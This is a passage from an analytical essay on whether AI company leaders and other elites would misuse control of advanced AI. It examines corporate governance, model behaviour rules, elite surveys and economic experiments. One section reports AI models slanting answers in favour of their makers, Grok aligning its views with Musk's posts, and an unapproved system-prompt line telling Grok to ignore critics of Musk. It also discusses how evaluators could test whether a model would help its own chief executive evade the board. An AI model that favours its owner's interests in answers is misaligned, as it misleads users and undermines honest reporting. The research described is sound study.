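The trust's value as a check depends on its members. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four: Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They are independent of management and investors. The fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, took a senior job at Anthropic. His move was not improper, but trustees who might want such a job have some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Trustees choose their own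 successors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal report, noted that Anthropic still had not disclosed the trust's terms. The company then included the trust agreement among the filing's exhibits, having kept it private for three years and published it only when it wanted to sell shares. A leader who wanted the public to be able to rely on this safeguard could have published the agreement much earlier.

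### OpenAI's foundation and company

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit foundation and a business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The foundation appoints the business's directors and can replace them. When the business converted, the foundation owned about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%, but Microsoft had no power to choose the board. OpenAI says this structure lets the business raise money by selling ordinary shares while the foundation keeps it committed to the mission.

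Altman has no special class of stock. The board of the business can dismiss him, and the foundation can replace that board. This concession is smaller than it looks next to Musk's or Zuckerberg's, because the foundation's directors choose their own successors. When the structure took effect, nearly all of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, so they were mostly supervising themselves. An evenly split board ordinarily takes no action, so a tied vote on dismissing the chief executive would leave him in place.

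The two attorneys general hold the strongest outside check. Their agreements with OpenAI require the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The agreements have no fixed end date, but OpenAI might ask to change them. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," one person told Fortune in June. The same person would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for a change because its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

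OpenAI is also the only laboratory where a board has used its power to remove the leader, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to fire him but could not have kept the staff without him. A leader with no voting shares can therefore be harder to remove than it appears from the charter. Altman's lack of voting shares is weak evidence that he doesn't want control, because he has had reason since 2023 to think he could keep his job without them.

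### The same questions for governments

The US Constitution lets Congress remove a president and bars anyone from being elected more than twice. Trump wrote neither rule, so they are evidence of how long he may hold power, not of what he wants. Xi was already in office when China's legislature voted 2,958 to two in March 2018 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. State media said the change aligned the presidency with the leadership of the party and the military, and did not mean that anyone would rule for life. Those two posts did have no term limit, but China could instead have aligned all three by limiting them all.

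### Protecting a mission or keeping power

Anthropic argues that its founders need control to protect the mission. In its filing, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, had reported in August that the purpose of this control was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The danger is real, because shareholders who could replace the board might force the company to release a model that the founders thought unsafe, or to drop the limits over which it lost its business with the Pentagon.

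The other reading is that founders like being in charge and that a mission is the most respectable reason they can give. The Class F share fits this reading in one respect, because it lets Anthropic's founders give away most of their stake without losing control. A founder with ten-vote shares loses votes with every share he gives away. If Anthropic's founders keep their 80% pledge, their combined stake will shrink to about 2%, but they will still have 50.1% of the votes. That could be admirable, because they would have little money at stake when deciding whether to stop. It would also leave them with power over a company whose losses fell almost entirely on others.

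Founders who care mainly about the mission and founders who care mainly about power both want protection from shareholders, so we can't distinguish them by the clauses that provide it. Clauses that protect the mission from the founders are more informative, because a founder who cares mainly about power would resist them. One who cares mainly about the mission should accept that they might one day threaten it, and should let an independent body dismiss them. They should also be willing to let their control lapse when they leave their job, or after ten years unless outside shareholders renew it.

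By that standard, SpaceX and Meta place almost no restraints on their founders. Anthropic's documents are mixed. The trust's right to choose most directors and the rule for deadlocks are hard to explain as bids for power. The override and the lack of a fixed end date are somewhat more consistent with a wish to keep power. The override's effect depends on whether employees would side with the trust against a popular founder, and OpenAI's employees did not side with their board in 2023.

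Readers also can't tell from these clauses whether a founder sincerely believes that nobody else can be trusted with the mission or simply wants power, because either kind of founder would write the same charter. The difference may not matter much to people who have to live under the result, since neither founder would allow for the possibility of being wrong.

### What the rules tell a model to do about its maker

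A charter restrains leaders through people who can vote them out. Leaders with very capable AI might need fewer people, so it matters whether the AI would help them abuse power. Several companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules are relevant to that.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the most direct answer. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by methods widely seen as fair, such as winning elections or making better products, or by fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether that person is acting openly and whether courts, voters or the press could still hold them to account. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct,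 Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being retrained or shut down.

That limit is reasonable, because an AI that fights its makers whenever it thinks they are corrupt would be dangerous if it were mistaken. But a leader whose model refused to help could still retrain it or use another one. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company has said that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

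OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. A model could refuse to help with a coup on the grounds of harm or human agency, but the order of the values doesn't settle what it should do if the people who set the boundaries were planning the coup. A model that defers to human oversight is less likely to seize power itself, but its deference also makes the overseers' honesty more important.

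The same four questions apply to the rules written for AI models. The answer to the second is discouraging, because the company can change these rules whenever it likes. A clause that requires a model to refuse its own maker is some evidence of good intentions, because a leader who planned to misuse the model would have to remove the clause, and people would notice if the company did so openly. The clause would be much stronger evidence if an outside body had to approve its removal.

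### Models that favor their makers

A written rule shows what a company wants people to think its model does, and perhaps what it wants the model to do. Researchers can check how the model actually behaves. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. The researchers gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 differently worded requests for discussion, and scored how favorable the answers were. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

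Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable about their own makers than about other companies. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in 100,000 tries. They found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. A score of 1 on their scale would mean that a model was entirely favorable about its maker and entirely unfavorable about every other company. The score for xAI was 0.15, which is small, but a model that scored near 1 would be too obviously biased to use.

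The most slanted answers illustrate the effect. One story described a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and Claude advised, "Keep your subscription." DeepSeek's model dismissed an allegation that the company had improperly harvested OpenAI's data as a direct competitor's unsubstantiated claim, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own data. Some of this advice may be sensible. The bias is visible only when these answers are compared with how the same models treat other companies, so an ordinary user would not notice it.

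The results for the Chinese companies rest on only roughly 15 stories about DeepSeek and 12 about Alibaba, so a slight bias at Alibaba could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also used a Google model to pick out the most damaging stories. If that model was biased toward Google, it may have left out some of the worst stories about the company.

The companies' promises were a poor guide to their models' behavior. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ruled out selective emphasis in pursuit of an agenda, and xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking. Finke and Casper found no published statements from Google or Alibaba about conflicts of interest in their models, yet those models did not show the bias.

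Amodei and Altman may not have ordered the bias. Finke and Casper also consider that developers might have caused it by accident, or that it might have emerged without anyone choosing it. For instance, a model trained on many of its maker's own documents might have more information about the company's side of a story than about its critics' side. All seven companies have a commercial reason to want favorable treatment, but three apparently didn't get it, so the motive alone doesn't explain the pattern. The companies' response will be better evidence of their values, because they now know about the bias and can try to remove it.

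In July 2025, users noticed that when they asked Grok for its view on Israel and Gaza, it searched for Elon Musk's posts on X before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk thought in order to align with the company. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the behavior, thought it was probably unintended. xAI then instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

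In an earlier case, in February 2025, Grok's system prompt did include an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without approval and that the company had reversed it. If his account is right, Musk didn't ask for this either, but one employee was able to change a widely used model's answers about its owner, and employees may try to please a powerful owner without being asked.

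Neither case is strong evidence of what Musk wants, because xAI corrected both after the public had found out, when almost any company would have. The cases do suggest that a controller could end up with a loyal AI without requesting one, and would then have to decide privately whether to fix it. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models could test for such loyalty by asking a model to help its own chief executive evade the board, making the same request on behalf of a rival's chief executive, and seeing whether it refuses both.

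## Surveys of technology founders, AI staff, the wealthy and security officials

Charters and lawsuits are evidence about particular leaders, but an observer also needs a base rate. Surveys are the most direct way to get one, because researchers can ask hundreds of founders, officers or rich people the same question and compare their answers with the public's. Most surveys are anonymous, so even if Altman or Zuckerberg has filled one in, outsiders can't identify his answers.

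### Technology founders in 2017

The most thorough survey of technology founders is nearly ten years old. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, drew a random sample of the founders and chief executives listed in 2013 in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They ran trial surveys on some of them, registered their predictions, and emailed 4,245 others in the last week of February 2017. They got 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and kept the 603 from US citizens and residents. Most respondents were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital, but few ran anything as large as today's AI laboratories.

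The researchers asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions. Only about 72 people in the public sample said they were millionaires, so comparisons between founders and other rich people are rough.

The founders leaned heavily Democratic. In the 2016 election, 75% supported Hillary Clinton and 9% Donald Trump. Most favored higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83%) and universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82%). But 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence.

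Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose among four positions, each combining a view on whether to regulate business tightly with a view on whether to tax the wealthy to fund social programs.

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
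| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
| Democrats in the public | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| Republicans in the public | 29% | 35% | 9% | 27% |
| Millionaires in the public | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |

The founders' combination of views is unusual and doesn't fit the common picture of Silicon Valley as libertarian. Only 24% of founders said they would like to live in a society where the government provided only defense and police, compared with 68% of Republican donors. The comparison with the public is less reliable. In the public sample, 44% of Democrats agreed with the libertarian statement, but about 90% of Democrats also wanted to tax the wealthy for social programs, so at least a third of Democrats must have endorsed both. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which probably makes the founders look less libertarian relative to the public than they are.

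### Self-interest or principle

To test whether founders who oppose regulation are only protecting their own industry, the researchers asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Founders who cared only about technology companies should have judged the florists more harshly, but 93% of founders thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, only 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans called Uber's pricing fair, and most people in both parties called the florists' unfair.

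This is good evidence that founders weren't just making excuses for technology firms, but weaker evidence that their answers reflect a value. Someone may call higher fares fair because they have learned that higher fares bring out more drivers, or because they set prices for a living and sympathize with others who do.

In a 2018 survey of Stanford students, 57% of computer science majors, about the same share as founders, chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology majors. Few of these students could have had a company to protect, so this is limited evidence that the industry attracts people who already hold these views. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the students may have been thinking of their future interests.

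The founders' support for higher taxes is harder to interpret, because the taxes would cost them money but endorsing them in a survey doesn't. The researchers point out that technology entrepreneurs' campaign donations also lean Democratic, so their party loyalty went beyond what they said. But a donation doesn't show which of a party's policies the donor wants, and a founder could easily give to Democrats because of immigration or gay marriage.

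Two other results bear more directly on how a controller might treat people. Among founders, 44% agreed that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of Americans', the highest share in any group. That suggests unusually wide concern for others, at least among a large minority. Founders also scored very low on authoritarianism, but the scale measures how much a person values conformity, using questions about whether children should be obedient or self-reliant, curious or well-mannered. A founder could therefore score low and still insist on making every decision at work.

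### How technology leaders' politics have moved

Malhotra, who co-wrote the survey, doubted a few years later that its results still held. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), he conjectured that technology elites were becoming more conservative on issues besides regulation, though he said he had no survey evidence. He cited their opposition to Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates, their resistance to some demands for racial equity after 2020, and their impatience with limits on speech. The Biden administration had also become more hostile to the industry.

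Events since then fit his conjecture. In 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, and Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect him. Altman, Zuckerberg and Pichai attended the inauguration in January 2025, and Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC later that year. But a few famous people can change their politics, or their tactics toward a new president, without hundreds of lesser-known founders doing the same. Attending an inauguration is especially weak evidence, because an executive whose company depends on the government has a reason to go whoever won.

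The 2017 figures would describe today's AI leaders poorly even if the founders' views had not changed since. The sample came from a 2013 list, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the questions about regulation concerned taxis, gig workers, drones and self-driving cars. Someone who thinks Uber should be free to set its fares may still want the government to inspect a model that could help make a biological weapon, and several AI leaders have asked for such rules.

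The finding that founders dislike regulation is probably the one that remains most accurate. Students shared this dislike, founders applied it even to industries they had no stake in, and Malhotra's conjecture gives no reason to think it has weakened. It is less certain that founders still support redistribution, since he thinks their other views may have moved right.

### Wealthy Americans in general

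The best-known survey of the very rich found a different pattern. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area in 2011 and published the results in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). The median respondent had a net worth of $7.5 million. Only 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public. Only 35% thought it should spend whatever was necessary to give all children good public schools, compared with 87% of the public.

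With 83 people, chance alone could move these percentages by up to about 11 points, but the gaps are much larger than that. The survey is less convincing about the very richest people. Page and his colleagues found signs that those with more than $40 million were even more conservative, but the sample can't have included many of them.

The wealthy Chicagoans and the technology founders seem to disagree about taxes, but part of the difference may come from the wording. "Heavy taxes" to redistribute wealth is a stronger proposal than some tax increase for people earning over $1 million. The Chicagoans were also richer than many of the founders, and they answered six years earlier. An AI executive is both a technology founder and a very rich person, so the starting estimate of the executive's views depends heavily on which group is used. The founders are probably the better comparison because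 they share the executive's industry, but neither group is close to the executives in wealth. At the price in November's stock market listing, each Anthropic co-founder's shares were worth more than 2,000 times the median Chicago respondent's wealth.

### Who AI researchers trust, and whose interests they count

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The respondents most trusted international and scientific organizations to shape AI in the public interest. They trusted most Western technology companies moderately and national militaries little. Most strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected much less to work on military logistics.

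Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. More than 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI. These answers show what the public would want from whoever controls AI, but they would be more useful here if Anthropic had published its own employees' answers to the same questions.

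In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The typical respondent in both groups would give an AI system some moral consideration once they were about two-thirds confident that it had such experiences. Both groups were split on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake, and both put this well below protecting animals or the environment.

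The researchers and the public differed more over restrictions. Developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, according to 41% of the public but only 17% of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted the government to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers split almost evenly, 41% to 40%. Researchers were no more inclined than the public to reject regulation forever, and 78% of them opposed never regulating.

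The two groups disagreed most clearly about limits on the researchers' own field. Self-interest could explain this, as could the researchers' knowledge of how hard it would be to write a workable rule. The groups' forecasts don't explain it, because both gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance that such AI would exist.

Some critics infer researchers' values from what they write. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite an analysis by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine learning papers, in which values related to performance far outnumbered ethical principles and users' rights. They take this finding as a warning that the field may neglect harms. The finding is weak evidence of what researchers want for its own sake, because a paper about a faster algorithm has to show that the algorithm is fast.

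### What Anthropic's staff expect

The largest recent survey of people inside a frontier laboratory mostly measured expectations rather than values. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of Anthropic staff and American adults in August 2026. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public. Among staff, 91% expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

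These answers don't show whether Anthropic's employees are generous, or whom they would like to see in charge. Two people with identical values could give opposite answers because one of them works with AI all day. Employees with shares in an AI company may also find it pleasant to believe in rapid progress, and Anthropic published the results in the same month it filed to sell stock.

The survey still helps separate values from beliefs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. If staff and the public disagree about slowing AI down, this may therefore be partly because they expect different things from it, and showing them the same evidence might bring their views closer.

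A similar survey could show how many people inside Anthropic want to give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which anonymous sources cannot establish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX could each ask all their staff, with concrete examples, and publish the percentages. The answers would be only indirect evidence about each chief executive, but they would show what employees might refuse to do, which mattered when OpenAI dropped its "countries plan".

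### Officers and security officials

In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi used surveys from 1998 and 1999 to compare the views of American officers, civilian leaders and the public on using military force. Officers were less willing than civilian leaders without military experience to use force for purposes such as protecting human rights abroad. Once a war had started, though, officers wanted fewer limits on how much force to use.

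Respondents also said how many American deaths they would accept to achieve particular goals. For stabilizing a democratic government in Congo, the average answer was 284 among military leaders, 484 among civilian leaders and 6,861 among the public. A few very large answers can dominate an average like this, so the public's figure shouldn't be taken literally. Still, the military leaders' low figure is evidence against the idea that they are careless with their soldiers' lives. The question didn't measure their concern for foreigners' lives, which would matter just as much if one of them came to direct very capable AI.

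Paul Lushenko, an army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at American war colleges in 2023 about military AI. He found that they could support adopting AI-enabled weapons they did not fully trust. Fear that an adversary will adopt them first would explain this, and the laboratories' leaders give the same reason for racing. If that is the explanation, an officer's support for autonomous weapons is poor evidence that the officer wants machines to make decisions about killing.

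War college students are mostly mid-career and senior officers, but political appointees such as Hegseth decide which contracts to sign and which suppliers to threaten. Too few people hold such posts for a survey to be very informative. Communist Party leaders in China are even harder to survey, because no independent pollster can ask them sensitive questions and publish the answers.

### How much elites differ from everyone else

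Where there is no survey of the right elite, researchers could use surveys of ordinary people instead. Joshua Kertzer examined how risky this is in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), comparing 162 treatments from experiments run on both political elites and the public. In a typical experiment, half of the participants might read that a president threatened another country and then backed down, while the other half read a different story. Kertzer found that elites and the public reacted more alike than political scientists commonly assume.

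He also analyzed surveys of foreign policy views covering 43 years. Elites and the public often held different opinions, but much of the gap arose because elites are more educated and more often male, not because they knew more about the subject. An observer who wants to guess what officials think could therefore reasonably start with members of the public of similar age, sex and education.

Two groups can react to information in the same way and still hold different values. Suppose a briefing about an enemy's weapons raises support for an attack from 20% to 30% among the public and from 60% to 70% among officials. The briefing has the same effect on both groups, but most officials favor an attack and most of the public do not. Demographics don't explain every gap either, since founders still opposed regulation more than other people did after Broockman and colleagues adjusted for education,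 gender, age and income. The politicians and officials in Kertzer's experiments also gained their positions differently from a founder with voting control, and few of them had as much power over other people.

### When most people do not answer

A low response rate can make any of these results misleading. Suppose researchers email 1,000 AI executives and ask whether they would share control of very capable AI with an elected government. Only 100 reply, and 60 of them say yes. Based on the replies alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 900 would share control, to 96%, if all of them would.

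The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, but even a moderate difference matters. If 40% of the executives who ignored the email would share control, the true figure is 42%, and the survey has turned a minority into a majority. In general:

error = share who did not respond × difference between those who responded and those who did not

Here the error is 0.9 × 20 points, or 18 points. Pollsters' published margin of error doesn't include this, because it covers only chance differences in who gets sampled. Emailing 10,000 executives instead would shrink the published margin but not the 18-point error.

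The same arithmetic applies to the founders' survey, which 84% of the founders did not answer. Of those who did, 60% favored redistribution without tight regulation. This would not be a majority of all the founders if those who didn't reply were about 12 points less likely to hold that view than those who did. A gap of that size is possible, because a founder who had supported Trump might well have ignored an email from Stanford researchers a month after the inauguration. The result for tight regulation alone is more secure, since 79% of respondents opposed it, with or without redistribution. Founders who didn't reply would have to be about 35 points less likely to oppose it to eliminate that majority, which is hard to believe.

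Broockman and colleagues compared respondents with everyone on their list. Founders of companies that had closed were less likely to reply, and correcting for this and other known differences did not change the results. But researchers can correct only for what they can observe, such as a company's funding, and Crunchbase does not record personal traits such as greed.

People who do reply may give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. Questions about power are prone to this bias, since hardly anyone will tell a pollster that they want to rule the world. We should be more skeptical of the founders' support for taxing millionaires than of their wish to make firing easier, because the second answer was less likely to impress a university researcher.

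Researchers can reduce this bias by showing half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would rather control advanced AI myself than leave it to voters." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.8, about 30% of respondents agree with the sensitive statement.

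The method needs a large sample. With 300 people in each half, the estimate could easily be off by 14 points, and with 50 in each half, by about 35. The method would be useless for the heads of the leading laboratories, since there are only about a dozen of them.

### The one who ends up in control

Even a perfect survey describes a group, and one atypical member of that group may end up controlling advanced AI. In 2017, someone who used the average technology founder to predict which kind of founder would be influential in Washington would have expected a Clinton supporter who disliked unions. The founder who mattered most in the 2024 election was Musk, who backed Trump. Only 9% of the surveyed founders had backed Trump in 2016.

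Whoever wins a race for control isn't a random draw from the founders, either. Suppose 5 in 100 leaders would use advanced AI to crush their opponents, and their ruthlessness makes each of them five times as likely to win as each of the other 95. The chance that one of them wins is then 21%, not 5%. A survey could in principle find the 5%, if the ruthless leaders answered honestly, but it couldn't measure how much their ruthlessness helps them, which matters just as much in this example.

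## Experiments on how wealthy and powerful people treat others

A founder who tells a pollster that millionaires should pay more tax loses nothing by saying so. Experimenters can test people with choices that cost them real money, usually by having them play the dictator game. One person (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to share with a stranger, who has to accept the decision.

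The dictator game is relevant because the stranger can't refuse, retaliate or leave. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the stranger can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything, so a selfish person might offer half out of caution. A dictator doesn't have that reason to share, and neither would someone whose AI systems had made other people's cooperation unnecessary.

In Christoph Engel's meta-analysis of 616 versions of the dictator game, people still gave away 28% of the money on average, according to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*. About 64% gave something. Most players were students, so researchers have since looked for richer and more influential ones.

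### Sharing their own money

*Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), by Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy, found that Dutch millionaires were generous, especially to poor people. The researchers recruited more than 600 people with at least €1 million in the bank and gave them €100 to divide. Those paired with someone on a low income gave away about €71 on average, while those paired with another millionaire gave about half. The millionaires were also more generous to poor recipients in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, where the recipient could punish them, so they evidently did not need the threat of punishment to share.

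Their average age was 64, which may explain some of this. *Aging and wisdom* reports Engel's finding that elderly people in the dictator role almost always gave at least half, although two of three later studies found no significant link with age.

Students at Yale Law School looked much less generous. Raymond Fisman and colleagues had 208 of them play dictator games between 2007 and 2013, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). The researchers varied the price of giving, so that giving reduced the total payout in some rounds and keeping the money reduced it in others. When giving reduces the total payout, a player who cares most about that total (efficiency) gives less, while one who cares most about equality spends more on the recipient to make up the loss.

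About 80% of the law students put efficiency first, compared with about half of a sample of American adults. The students were also more selfish than the adults, even though Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one. Daniel Markovits, one of the researchers, told the Yale Daily News, "It's an eliteness effect" (*Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*). But undergraduates at Berkeley, whom the researchers considered less elite, were more selfish than the Yale students, so selfishness did not simply rise with status.

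The finding about selfishness has not held up. In *Are elites really less fair-minded?*, Nax and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the elites had played interactive versions of the game, while the general public had played the standard one. When they used standard rules for everyone, they found no significant difference between the classes, and any hint of a difference was in the opposite direction.

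### Dividing other people's money

A dictator who keeps the money may be selfish or may think the recipient doesn't deserve it. To rule out selfishness, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, asked 271 Cornell MBA students to divide money between two other people. The researchers hired online workers for a short task and paired them, with $6 for the winner and nothing for the loser. The winner was either the worker who did better on the task or the one picked by a coin toss. Each student then decided how much money to move from the winner to the loser.

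Preuss and colleagues measured the results with the Gini coefficient, which here is 0 if both workers get the same amount and 1 if one of them gets everything. When a coin toss decided the winner, the students left an average Gini of 0.43, equivalent to the winner keeping about $4.30 of the $6. The average over four surveys of Americans was 0.29, or about $3.90. The gap is less certain than these averages suggest, because the students differed clearly from only two of the four surveys. Wealth doesn't seem to explain it, since Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth, whom one of the surveys covered, let the winner keep about $3.80.

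The students' dislike of waste was more distinctive. In a third version, the loser received only 50 cents for every dollar taken from a lucky winner. This raised the students' Gini coefficient by 0.21, compared with 0.01 in the one survey that included the same test. In that survey, people with household incomes above $100,000 reacted almost as strongly as the students (0.17). Cornell's undergraduate business students behaved much like the MBA students. These results independently support the Yale result about efficiency, using a design in which no player could profit from the answer.

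Someone with these views might be happy to spread the gains from AI widely if that were cheap, but object if taxes and bureaucracy wasted much of the gains. But the MBA students let lucky winners keep most of the money even when sharing it cost nothing. This result matters because much of the wealth from AI may go to people who happened to own the right shares.

### Trust and threats among chief executives

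Leaders who still depend on other people also have to decide whom to trust. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) studied this with 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, most of whom they met at an industry conference, and 126 students. Half of each group could send money to an anonymous partner from the same group. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner, now in the dictator's position, chose how much to return. Executives started with $20 each and students with $2, so that both would take the game seriously.

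The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students. They sent 59% of their money, while the students sent 40%, and they returned 44% of what they received, while the students returned 32%. This is evidence against the idea that only selfish people get to run companies. However, the executives were also older, richer and more often male than the students, so the difference may not come from running a company.

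In another version, senders could threaten their partner with a fine for returning less than they had asked for. Of the 38 executives who sent money, 23 made the threat, and it backfired. Their partners returned 33% of the money, while the partners of executives who chose not to make the threat returned 61%. Executives who threatened a fine finished with $20 on average, the same as if they had sent nothing. Those who sent money without threatening a fine finished with $33.

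The senders chose whether to threaten, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap, though the gap remained after Fehr and List adjusted for how much each had sent. Students used the threat even more often than the executives did (79%). Most of the executives either did not foresee how their partners would react or wanted to be able to punish them even at a cost to themselves.

*The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), by Brad LeVeck and colleagues, reports on ultimatum games among 102 people with long experience of international policy or business strategy. According to the supplement, the participants knew their opponents had similar experience. The participants were more likely than students or the general public to reject a low offer, giving up money to avoid being treated unfairly. Someone with that habit who controls advanced AI might be harder to bribe,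 but also quicker to punish others.

### Recipients, stakes and observers

These studies conflict less than they first appear to. The MBA students were dividing other people's money, so they could tolerate inequality and still be generous with their own. The law students' selfishness probably came from the rules of the game. It is less clear how far the millionaires' generosity would extend to other situations.

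Millionaires gave much more to poor people than to each other. An experiment with 7,722 people in Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United States also found that people gave substantially less money to recipients of higher status (PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money*, 2022). None of these games included an opponent, but someone who controls advanced AI is most likely to mistreat rivals and critics.

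The low stakes probably also encouraged giving. A gift of €100 is at most a ten-thousandth of a millionaire's wealth, so, like a billionaire's pledge, it is weak evidence of what the giver would do if giving required a real sacrifice. In the four-country experiment, people of higher status had plenty of money and gave more of it than others, but they gave less time, which participants could donate by working on a tedious task.

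James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested this outside the laboratory in *Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment* (2021). They delivered envelopes, some containing cash, to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them than poor households did, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the pressures of poverty and for how little the money mattered to the rich.

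Experiments with even tiny real stakes are more informative than hypothetical questions, because they reveal differences between people that the questions hide. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025), answers clustered around an equal split when people divided imaginary money, and were more spread out when a real pound was at stake.

Being watched may also make the rich more generous. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) combined 471 studies covering 2.3 million people and found a tiny correlation, 0.065, between higher social class and helping others. If half of all people were upper class and half were generous, about 53% of the upper class would be generous, compared with 47% of everyone else. The correlation was also 0.065 when other people could see the behavior, but only 0.016 when they could not.

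Wu (2025) acknowledges in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* that few studies have compared public and private generosity. One explanation in the paper is that the upper classes care somewhat more about the reputation that public generosity brings. If so, an upper-class person who controlled advanced AI and no longer needed a good reputation might become less generous. Laboratory games can't settle this because the experimenters record every choice, so players are never entirely unobserved.

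### Giving people power at random

Wealth is only a rough proxy for power over other people. It is also hard to tell whether power changes people or whether a certain kind of person seeks it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided the second problem by assigning power at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

In the first experiment, 162 Swiss business students acted as leaders and decided what they and their followers would earn. Every leader could accept a default split, give the followers slightly more, or take an extra 50 points by reducing the followers' earnings by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some could also choose to take 150 points by reducing the followers' earnings by 180.

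Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of taking points at their follower's expense. The chance was about 60% for leaders with either three followers or a fourth option, and 78% for leaders with both.

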